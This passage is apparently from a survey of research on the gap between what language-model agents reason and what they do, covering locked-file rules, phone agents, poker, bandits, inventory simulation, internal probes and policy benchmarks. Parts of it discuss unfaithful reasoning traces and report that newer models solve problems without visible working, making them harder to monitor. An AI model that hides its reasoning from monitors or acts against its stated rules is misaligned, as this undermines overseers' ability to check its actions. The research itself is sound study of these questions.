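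### Notes that go out of date

Earlier reasoning helps an agent that isn't reasoning now. Mouseli and Moayedi had models choose a command directly in 400 saved decisions per model. With the earlier reasoning in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B made 1.25 violations per 100 decisions, compared with 9.75 when it saw only the earlier commands. Part of this improvement came from caution, as the model also made fewer of the moves that the task required. Earlier reasoning also helped an agent that was reasoning at every turn. In episodes of sixteen turns with seven toggles, keeping it reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

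But a note records the state at the time the agent wrote it, and the state can change later. Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 decisions for each model at which an earlier note had correctly described a file as unlocked, but the latest message announced a toggle that locked it. Without current reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases, and Qwen3.5-9B in 17. Qwen3-8B did so in only 10 cases when the notes were missing, so the outdated notes made it less safe.

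Reasoning again before the command made both models respond more to the new event, but not reliably. Qwen3-8B still tried to move the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the job had toggled the same file earlier in the episode, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. It seems to have confused the two announcements. Labelling each announcement with its position, as in "Event after command 4", cut these errors from 26 to 13 in a rerun, although the labels did not show which files were locked. The labels had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

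The models' direct answers about the state showed a similar bias towards old information. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether each file was locked and measured how well its answers separated locked files from unlocked ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, it scored 0.99 when the last value written in the history was still correct, but 0.28 after an odd number of toggles, so it tended to give the outdated value. With reasoning, that score rose to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on the outdated values with or without reasoning, which is close to chance.

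### Why a correct state isn't enough

If reasoning helped only by working out the locks, an accurate list of them should help just as much. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on another 400 saved prompts per model, changing only the text that came just before the command. These violation rates are higher than those for whole episodes and can't be compared with them directly:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
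|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| As many dots as the reasoning has tokens | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning written for another episode | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

The dots had almost no effect, as in the 2022 arithmetic test by Wei and colleagues. The table of locks helped, but far less than the model's own reasoning. With the table, Qwen3-8B attempted 101 moves or deletions instead of 43, so it broke the rule more often in total (32 times instead of 21) even though it broke it at a lower rate. Some of these figures are based on as few as 25 attempts, but the gap between the table and the model's own reasoning is large for both models.

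The violations in the original episodes suggest the same thing. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file that the history had last described as locked and that had not been toggled since, so there was no change to track. The model could say almost perfectly whether such files were locked, but it still tried to move them. Reasoning seems to help both with working out the state and, separately, with connecting it to the commands that the rules allow.

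### Following the wrong reasoning

Because a model's actions follow its reasoning so closely, mistaken reasoning can lead it to violate a constraint stated in the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that were identical except that one log file was locked in the first and unlocked in the second. They had each model reason about both versions and then swapped the two traces. Neither model ever moved the locked file when given the reasoning for the locked version. Given the reasoning for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. They moved the file almost exactly as often when it really was unlocked, so the history in the prompt, which said that the file was locked, hardly affected the choice.

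The same thing happened to Qwen3-8B when it had to work out from a toggle whether a file was locked. It moved a locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. The swap had less effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved a locked file in 7 of 303 pairs with its own reasoning and in 12 with the swapped reasoning. But Qwen3.5-9B also rarely moved files that a toggle had unlocked, even with its own reasoning, so it may have been reluctant to move any file whose lock had changed.

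So an agent that relies on its trace to follow a rule can also break the rule because of its trace. Qwen3-8B acted on the artificial swapped traces, and also on its own reasoning when it made the 21 stale-note errors.

A wrong fact in the trace affects the agent's action less than a wrong conclusion does. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the explicit statements about a file's lock, the agent's decision about whether to move the file changed in just one pair. One edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone.

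## Where the break between reasoning and action occurs

Suppose an agent needs block A, but block B is on top of it. If the agent tries to pick up A without first moving B, it may have gone wrong at any of three links between the state of the world and its action.

- Belief about the state: the agent has to register that B is on A. If it has lost track of B, the rest of its reasoning can be sound and the action will still fail.
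- Inference to a conclusion: from that fact and the rules, the agent has to conclude that it must move B first. It may write that B is on A and decide to pick up A anyway.
- Conversion into an action: the agent has to turn its conclusion into a command that the environment accepts. It may decide to unstack B from A and then issue "unstack A from B".

VAL would reject the plan in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Checking the state again would help an agent that has lost track of B, but not one that swaps the names in its commands. A knowing-doing gap can arise at inference or at conversion. Researchers have measured the gap in tasks involving phones, poker, slot machines and warehouses, but they differ in which correct statement they count as "knowing", and this accounts for much of the apparent disagreement in their results.

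### Four combinations

If reasoning and action can each be right or wrong, there are four combinations. For the covered block, they are:

| | Unstacks B (right) | Tries to pick up A (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "B is on A, so I have to move B first" (right) | Both right | Knowing-doing gap |
| Writes "A is clear, so I can pick it up" (wrong) | Right action despite the reasoning | Both wrong |

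A success rate counts only actions, so an agent that acts correctly despite faulty reasoning scores as well as one that gets both right. The difference matters when the task changes, because an agent that misjudged whether A was clear but still acted correctly may fail the next time. Reading only the traces can miss wrong actions, since an agent whose traces are always right can still issue the wrong command.

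### Obeying a rule and giving the real reason

Whether an action complies with a constraint depends only on the action and the state. A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what caused the action. An agent can therefore comply with a constraint while its trace is unfaithful, or violate the constraint while its trace is faithful.

In the folder experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi, Qwen3-8B sometimes concluded that a locked file was unlocked, then moved it. The model also acted on swapped reasoning, so its written conclusion probably caused the move. That makes the trace faithful in this respect, but the agent still broke the rule against moving locked files.

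An agent can comply with a rule even when its stated reasoning is unfaithful. Suppose an agent always moves the first file on the list. It writes "alpha is unlocked, so I can move it", and alpha happens to be unlocked. The agent has obeyed the rule and its trace is true, but the lock did not affect its choice. Locking alpha would reveal this, since the agent would move the file anyway. In real models, misleading features of a prompt can influence an answer without appearing in the explanation, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 (cited in Wang 2026, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*).

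A reasoning trace that matches the action isn't necessarily faithful. To test whether it is, researchers have to change the trace or the situation and see whether the action changes too. Most measurements of the knowing-doing gap only compare the trace with the action.

### Phone agents that describe the right tap

In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted the four combinations for agents that operate a phone. At each step, the agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, writes a thought, and issues a command, such as a tap at particular coordinates. The benchmarks give one correct action for each step.

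Dong and colleagues used two metrics. Action accuracy, which they call exact match, is the share of steps at which the agent's action matches the correct one in both type and details. Reasoning accuracy, or ground-truth alignment, is the share at which the action implied by the thought matches it. They call a right thought followed by a wrong action an execution gap, and a wrong thought followed by a right action a reasoning gap. Both accuracies include the steps at which thought and action are both right, so those steps cancel out:

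reasoning accuracy − action accuracy = execution gap − reasoning gap.

Six agents with 7 to 32 billion parameters were each tested on three benchmarks. Reasoning accuracy was higher than action accuracy in 14 of the 18 comparisons, so execution gaps were usually more common than reasoning gaps. In a separate test of one family of agents, the execution gap shrank as the models grew but was still above 10% at 72 billion parameters. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which gives a gap of only about 9.2% for the 7-billion-parameter versions on the same benchmark.

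A larger problem is deciding which action a thought implies. Dong and colleagues used AgentCPM-GUI-8B for this, which was also one of the six agents they tested. Its input was each thought, the screenshot and, for some agents, the earlier steps. The screenshot was necessary because a thought such as "click the confirm button" contains no coordinates.

The evaluator could inflate the execution gap by filling in details missing from the agent's reasoning. Suppose an agent writes "I should go on to the next step" and then taps the wrong place. The evaluator can operate a phone, so it may find the right button from the screenshot alone. The agent then gets credit for correct reasoning that the evaluator supplied.

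The table shows results for the three agents on which Dong and colleagues compared the evaluator with people. The last column gives the share of checked thoughts on which the evaluator and the people disagreed. CAGUI is a benchmark of Chinese apps.

| Agent and benchmark | Action accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Execution gap | Evaluator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, AITZ | 76.3% | 70.4% | 3.5% | 22.6% |
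| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, CAGUI | 91.2% | 85.4% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, AndroidControl | 69.2% | 74.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AITZ | 58.9% | 66.1% | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, CAGUI | 68.4% | 81.7% | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidControl | 76.1% | 76.2% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, AITZ | 61.0% | 66.2% | 10.3% | 16.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, CAGUI | 61.0% | 79.9% | 21.8% | 21.1% |
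| GUI-Owl-7B, AndroidControl | 65.2% | 72.8% | 12.3% | 6.2% |

The largest execution gap, 21.8%, is for GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI. AgentCPM-GUI-8B had trained on Chinese apps and is far better than GUI-Owl-7B at CAGUI, so on this benchmark AgentCPM-GUI-8B would be most likely to fill in what a vague thought left out. That could explain the gap, but Dong and colleagues interpret the large gaps on CAGUI as difficulty in applying sound reasoning to unfamiliar screens. The numbers fit both explanations.

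In six of the nine rows, the evaluator's error rate is higher than the execution gap. Its errors could go in either direction, so those gaps aren't necessarily false. Some of the gap is probably real, because even if every error had inflated it, about 6 points would remain for GUI-Owl-7B on AndroidControl and about 5 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on CAGUI.

The human check may also have been too generous to vague thoughts, because the annotators could see the correct action when they judged whether a thought implied it. Dong and colleagues dropped every case on which the two annotators disagreed or that either found undecidable, so the error rates come from the clearer cases. A better test of inflation would give the evaluator thoughts from unrelated steps. If it still found many of the correct actions, it would have to be getting them from the screen.

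Strict matching can also create a reasoning gap. In one example, an agent in the New York Times app wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then pressed the phone's own back key. The benchmark listed the back key as the correct action, so it counted the step as a right action with wrong reasoning. Most people would say the agent did roughly what it had planned.

### Poker agents that label their decisions

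Wang's poker experiment also compared stated conclusions with actions, but there it was much easier to tell what the agent had concluded. The agents played Texas Hold'em. In the chain-of-thought condition, they reasoned in prose, wrote a line such as "DECISION: call", and finally gave the action in a format the game could read. Wang extracted the conclusion in two ways. One program searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match, and the other read the decision line. These are the shares of decisions in which the conclusion and the action differed:

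| Model | Conclusion from prose | Conclusion from decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 1.4% |

Of the three models, Wang describes only DeepSeek-Reasoner as trained to reason. It returns its reasoning in a separate field, so its answers contained almost no prose for the program to search. The other two models often mentioned several options before choosing one, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the program often picked the wrong option as the model's conclusion. This error caused nearly all of the apparent gap between conclusion and action.

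The action rarely differs from the decision line, but matching it is easy because the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. The decision line could almost count as part of the action. The result shows that these agents rarely fail to carry out a conclusion that is already written as an action.

Converting a decision into an action is much harder on a phone than in poker. An agent that has decided to tap the shopping cart still has to find the cart and give its coordinates. Dong et al. and Wang may therefore both be right, since conversion could fail often on screens and almost never in poker.

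### From an intention to an exact command

Text environments fall somewhere between the two. In *HaReCAP*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that repeatedly breaks a task into smaller ones until each is a single action. In a simulated kitchen, it might reach the subtask "pick up onion1 from board1". The subtask is correct, but the kitchen accepts only "Pick up onion1 from board1 using robot1", so the agent calls the model again to produce the exact wording.

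In successful runs with Qwen3.5-27B, such calls made up 24% and 30% of all calls in two versions of the kitchen and 46% in ALFWorld. Because these runs succeeded, the percentages show what share of calls conversion required, not how often it failed. Conversion often failed in GPT-3's household plans.

Liu and colleagues replaced many of the calls to the model with a lookup table built from earlier successes. The table contained 329 rules for the kitchen, each linking a type of subtask to a type of action. The agent used a rule only if it matched exactly one currently valid action, and otherwise called the model. On tasks it solved both with and without the table, the agent used 15–20% fewer tokens with the table. In the simpler version of the kitchen, it succeeded 75% of the time without the table and 74–76% with it, depending on how often a rule had to have worked before the agent could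 use it.

A lookup table can therefore handle routine conversion, at least when the environment supplies a list of valid actions. Liu and colleagues decided against rules for longer action sequences, partly because a sequence could start before its preconditions were met.

### Breaking a rule it has just written

If poker agents nearly always do what they decide, their mistakes must come from earlier in the process. To find out where, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write its working on labelled lines. One line gave its equity, which is roughly its chance of winning the pot, and another gave the pot odds. If calling costs c chips and the pot already holds P, the pot odds are

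c/(P + c).

Without later bets, calling c chips into a pot of P with equity E returns E(P + c) chips on average, so a call is profitable when E is greater than the pot odds, c/(P + c). The prompt based its rule on this: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. The agent had to restate the rule before giving its decision.

In one hand, it wrote that its equity was 0.42 and the pot odds were 0.167, as they would be if it had to pay 10 chips to call into a pot of 50. Raising requires an equity above

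0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217.

Since 0.42 is far above 0.217, the rule required a raise. The agent had just restated the rule correctly, but it decided to call because of "the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents", and then called. The action matched the decision, but the decision didn't follow from the agent's own numbers and rule, so the break was at inference.

The agent was given a rule, restated it and then broke it by calling. The game accepted the call because it was a legal move. The example holds even if the rule was a bad one. Calling might well have been good poker, since the rule is crude and doesn't account for how the other players might react.

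Wang compared the agent's decisions with those that the rule would give if the equity came from 500 simulated deals. The agent matched them 62.1% of the time. Among the errors that Wang could classify, the causes were:

| Cause | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Own stated rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline decision | 28.8% | 40.1% |

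Both models often got the inputs wrong, but Haiku misapplied its own rule in 11.3% of all the decisions that Wang could read in full, compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Reasoning training may explain the difference, though comparing two models from different developers isn't enough to establish that.

Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were in the cautious direction, such as calling when the rule said to raise. Wang argues that arithmetic errors would have gone in both directions, but that would be true only if the rule often said to fold. Any mistake is a cautious one when the rule says to raise, which it does with almost any hand when there is no bet to call. Two other findings are better evidence that Haiku was hedging. Its equity exceeded the threshold by 0.19 on average, too large a gap to be a slip in comparing two numbers. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically, without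 second thoughts about the hand, cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

### Working out the best button and pressing another

A bandit task is a simple decision problem in which an agent chooses among a few buttons, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. The agent has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks as the agent presses that button more, then picks the button with the highest score. It tries every button once before repeating any.

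*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five buttons. After one press each, green has given a reward of 1.41, red 0.45 and blue −1.91, while yellow and orange are untried. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus of 1 to a button pressed once, which brings green to 2.41. UCB still picks yellow because the agent hasn't tried it, whereas a greedy agent would press green again.

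Researchers asked Gemma2 27B, which isn't a reasoning-trained model, to write out the method, calculate a score for each button and then act on the scores. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the right one, which happened 87% of the time. But even when its reasoning was correct, the model took the greedy action 58% of the time and the best action only 21% of the time.

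These figures are a little uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy actions and its appendix gives 89% for correct reasoning. One explanation is that the 58% and 21% are shares of all decisions, not only of those with correct reasoning. The model would then have chosen the best action in 21/87, or about 24%, of the cases where it reasoned correctly, so the gap is large either way.

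Schmied and colleagues checked the scores the model calculated, not a decision it stated. Gemma may have worked out that yellow was best and then decided on green in its last sentence, much as Haiku calculated that it should raise but decided to call. The break would then be at inference. Because the study read the choice from the action alone, it can't show whether Gemma ever decided on yellow, so it doesn't contradict Wang's finding that agents do what they decide.

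Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, with the buttons' payouts as the reward, and both made better choices. With ten buttons, the share that the 2B model tried in a 50-press game also rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for pressing each untried button raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. The reasoning was important to the training. A 2B model trained without it barely matched an untrained one that wrote out its reasoning.

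According to the abstract, training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. This is plausible, but the 87% figure is for the untrained 27B model, and the training results show that smaller models played better. Those models could have improved by calculating better, following their calculations more closely, or both.

The 27B model improved a great deal without any training when the researchers made it try every button once at the start. It then played almost as well as UCB. So it could choose well among buttons it had tried, and most of its difficulty was in trying new ones.

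### Naming a problem and ordering the wrong amount

Researchers can check each decision directly in bandit problems and poker hands. In a longer task, a bad result may come from misunderstanding the situation or from responding poorly to it. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simulation to separate the two. For 26 weeks, an agent orders stock for an electronics importer while six hidden conditions change, including demand, port congestion and the state of a shipping canal. The agent sees only symptoms, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Each week, it must explain what it thinks is happening before it can place an order.

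Another language model reads each explanation and lists the problems it names. Deb and Krishnan compare this list with the hidden conditions to measure the agent's beliefs, and use its costs to measure its control. They score the costs against two programs:

skill = (C_base − C_agent)/(C_base − C_ref).

C_base is the cost of a simple rule that restocks to a fixed level and ignores every symptom. C_ref is the cost of a program that gets the same information as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, and picks the cheapest response from a short list. On one run the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

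Four models played the same 50 scenarios in mid-2026:

| Model | Problems detected | Skill | Ran short, problem named | Ran short, problem missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models noticed problems about equally well, usually in the week the problems began. But their skill scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and a negative score means that the simple rule would have been cheaper.

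Deb and Krishnan define the knowing-doing rate as how often the agent still ran short of stock in weeks when it correctly named a problem. The rate was highest, at 34–43%, in scenarios where the port stayed congested for weeks while demand rose. It is a poor measure of the gap between reasoning and action, as they partly acknowledge. Agents ran short less often when they missed a problem than when they named one, because the problems they missed tended to be mild. The rate also leaves out overspending. Grok 4.5 had the lowest rate of the four, but it lost money overall compared with the simple rule.

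The explanations show models both underreacting and overreacting to disruptions they had correctly identified. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 noted that the port was congested. It had no stock left but declined to order more because it had 104 units in transit, even though many of them were stuck behind the congestion. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but it fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 units on top of 117 already on the way, when customers were buying about 20 a week.

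Deb and Krishnan attribute these failures to control, but in the terms used here they are mostly failures of inference. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the right problem but drew the wrong conclusion about how much usable stock it had. It then acted exactly on that conclusion, and the simulation accepted every order.

Naming a problem also requires little understanding of it. An agent can write "port congestion" without knowing how long the congestion is likely to last, which largely determines how much to order. The reference program had the true probabilities, whereas the models had only a description in words. Missing knowledge could therefore explain some of the difference in cost, but it can't explain why models with the same description performed so differently.

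### Beliefs inside the network

Traces and explanations contain only what a model writes. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning-trained model, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from this activity where the model was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each state.

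Their belief-action gap is the value that the agent gives up by not choosing the best move according to its own estimated beliefs. Let γ(s, a) be the state that follows action a in state s, and let v be the value of a state. The gap for the chosen action a is

R = max_b E[v(γ(s, b))] − E[v(γ(s, a))],

where the averages run over the states that the agent might believe it is in, and b runs over all four moves.

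For example, suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent believes it is in cell 1 and a 20% chance that it believes it is in cell 2. Moving up is worth 1 from cell 1 and 0 from cell 2, and moving left is worth 0.5 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 2. Up is then worth 0.8 on average and left 0.6, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.2. If the agent knew which cell it was in, it could always get 1. The difference between 0.8 and 1 is due to uncertainty, and the measure leaves it out.

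Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The loss due to uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314, and the probes located the agent less accurately. Reasoning therefore seemed to make the agent's actions fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise. Mouseli and Moayedi's results are consistent with this, since an accurate list of locks helped their agents much less than reasoning did.

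The two gap figures are hard to interpret because they are not error rates and their units have no fixed meaning. Okcu and colleagues estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, so the scales may differ. The values also predicted only 29.2% of the moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the gap shrank under every setting they tried for one parameter of the value estimates, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

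In three cases, the agent moved into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. These are clear examples of a model choosing an action even though it can state that the action's precondition isn't met. But the researchers selected these cases from the agent's failures, and the model may not have used the fact that the direction was blocked when it chose the move.

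Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning causes the action. They gave the model a grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different move. The model gave an average probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and only 0.13–0.17 to the one that matched the grid. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice also usually changed its preference, even when the model had been more than 95% sure. These results are strong evidence that the text influences the action.

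The trace doesn't always show when the model decides. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points, forced a move each time, and found that the preferred move typically settled about halfway through. When the model explicitly announced its choice, its preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier. A reader could therefore mistake a late justification for the moment of decision.

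The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models and some changes in architecture, so the traces of future models may reveal less about where an action went wrong.

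## When more reasoning helps an agent obey constraints and when it hurts

Reasoning before each command made small models much less likely to touch a locked file, whereas Tree of Thoughts mostly lowered success even though it cost much more to run. These results seem to conflict partly because researchers measure different things. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the airline's policy.

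- Task success means that the episode ends as it should, here with the booking unchanged.
- Instruction compliance means that the agent keeps to its instructions along the way, for instance by asking for confirmation before it changes a booking.
- Valid tool calls means that every tool the agent calls exists and suits the request.

More reasoning can improve one of these and worsen another. The effect also depends on whether the added reasoning comes from a prompt, a switch, an effort setting or extra training.

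### Calling a tool when one is needed

For *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,076 tasks. Some need outside tools (checking today's weather), some need none (translating a text), and some need tools for only part of the work. The researchers first asked each model which tools a task needed, without letting it act, and then had it carry out the same task.

On the tasks that needed tools, Qwen3-235B without reasoning judged correctly but acted wrongly 43.87% of the time, and judged wrongly but acted correctly 1.29% of the time. Li and colleagues define the gap as the difference between these two rates, which was 42.58 points. With reasoning, the rates were 4.31% and 2.35%, so the gap was 1.96 points, and the pass rate rose from 63.87% to 98.04%.

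On tasks that needed no tool, the same change made the model worse at leaving the tools alone:

| Model | Gap when tools are needed (points) | Called no tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 42.58 | 45.48% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 1.96 | 18.93% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6.78 | 21.86% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 4.51 | 22.36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.00 | 22.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 3.87 | 14.45% |
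| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.51 | 31.62% |
| GPT-5 | 15.81 | 58.54% |

Part of Qwen3-235B's improvement may therefore come from calling tools more often, whether or not the task needs them. The measure of judgement has a similar weakness. Without reasoning, the model scored 98.71% on naming the tools for tasks that needed them but 8.04% on recognising that a task needed none, so it seems to have almost always answered that tools were necessary.

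The two other pairs in the table started with much smaller gaps, so they had less to gain. DeepSeek-R1 is trained to reason and still had a gap of 44.51 points, so reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model acts on its judgement. An unnecessary call is usually harmless, and Qwen3-235B's pass rate on the tasks without tools rose slightly with reasoning, from 90.45% to 93.22%. Unnecessary calls matter more when they cost money or change something.

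### Following a company's policy

τ-bench (tau-bench) tests whether an agent can follow a written policy manual while talking to a simulated customer and using the company's software to handle the customer's request. The original version covers a shop and an airline. Steel.dev's *τ-bench*, a leaderboard page, describes it as a test of reliability as much as capability. The benchmark's reliability measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

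Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) used τ-bench to test a tool that only adds Claude's thought to the log, much like a thought in ReAct. Claude can call it partway through its answer, after another tool has returned new information, to check that information against the policy. Anthropic's "extended thinking", by contrast, takes place before Claude starts its answer.

The news site The Decoder reported that Claude did 54% better than its baseline on the airline tasks. That is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 31% or from 50% to 77%. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of any instructions on how to use it. Anthropic originally recommended the tool for long chains of calls and "policy-heavy environments", and extended thinking for simpler tool use. In December 2025 it began recommending extended thinking in most cases, because that feature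 had improved.

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the think tool to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on four benchmarks. Success rose by 1.1 points on ScienceWorld and fell by 1.6 to 3.5 points on the other three. None of the four benchmarks centres on a policy manual, so the results don't directly test Anthropic's claim.

Reasoning did not consistently help older models on the airline tasks. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline*, a results page from a Princeton project that runs agents on many benchmarks, reports that o4-mini scored 22% at low effort and 18% at high effort. DeepSeek-V3 scored 18%, while the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1 scored 10%. The project's page for a cleaned-up version of the tasks, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark*, lists 50 tasks in the original set, so the o4-mini scores differ by two tasks and the DeepSeek scores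 by four.

Scores are now far higher on the successor, τ²-bench. Claude Fable 5 led its airline section with 80.2% on 22 October 2026, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. For the telecom section, in which the customer also has tools to use, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and an average of 78.6% across 30 models. These scores combine policy compliance with everything else a task requires, so they don't measure how often an agent broke the policy.

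### Turning up the effort

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that varies how much the same model reasons. *OccuBench* (2026) tested different settings on simulated professional tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 54.7% of the tasks with no reasoning and 82.2% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 70.2% at low effort to 73.8% at the maximum. The two ranges aren't comparable, because Claude was already reasoning at its lowest setting. Some reasoning may help a lot, and adding more may help only a little.

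In an earlier and much less favourable test, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared lower and higher effort for o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. Albayaydh and colleagues report this as more effort reducing accuracy in most runs, but "did not improve" also includes ties. If each run had been a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would happen about 40% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against a reliable benefit from higher effort, rather than evidence that it reduces accuracy.

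Albayaydh and colleagues also describe a 2026 study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably helped. According to the study, extra reasoning stops helping once the context is too full for the agent to use well, and more attempts don't reliably help because agents often can't tell which ones succeeded.

An average gain can also hide losses. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. In one comparison, the net gain was 16 tasks. Some of the losses may be due to chance, since an agent can solve a task once and fail it on a second attempt at the same setting. Still, a higher average doesn't guarantee a better result for someone who runs a task only once.

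A finding that effort made no difference also needs careful interpretation. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks at all five effort levels on two software tasks, so more effort couldn't have raised its score. On one of the tasks, the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that effort clearly increased the tokens two agents used but improved performance on only some measures.

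### Reasoning instead of looking

An agent can also reason about what a command would probably do when it could simply run the command. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for this in 3,908 attempts by 19 models to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They describe three patterns:

- The agent keeps planning and hardly acts.
- After an error, it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the result of the first.
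- It gives up or declares success because of what it predicts, without checking.

The second pattern directly breaks an execution constraint, since the environment expects one step at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt for overthinking from 0 to 10, without being told whether the fix had worked. As a check, four experts scored 20 of the attempts, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

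Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Among reasoning models, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 7.9 percentage points lower. But this comparison across models can't establish that overthinking caused the failures, because small models overthought more and would probably have fixed fewer bugs anyway. An agent may also start to behave erratically because it is already failing.

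The tests of OpenAI's o1 are more informative because the model stays the same, and they contradict the idea that more reasoning means more overthinking. At high effort, o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs, compared with 21.0% at low effort, and its overthinking score was lower (2.43 against 2.77). The paper reports the difference in overthinking scores as 35%, but the averages differ by only 14%. Cuadron and colleagues use "overthinking" to mean failing to use observations, which an agent can do even with a short trace.

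Changing the interface made a bigger difference than changing the reasoning effort. When o1 at high effort could submit actions through its built-in function calling instead of writing them as text, it fixed 47.7% of the bugs, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. The score is also useful for choosing between attempts. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower score fixed 27.3% of the bugs for $800, while a single run at high effort cost $1,400.

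### Losing track of the instruction

Instruction compliance is easiest to measure when a program can check it. The benchmark IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. ComplexBench has 1,150 prompts whose constraints depend on one another, so failing one can automatically fail others. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, ran both with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. These are some of the shares of constraints that the models satisfied:

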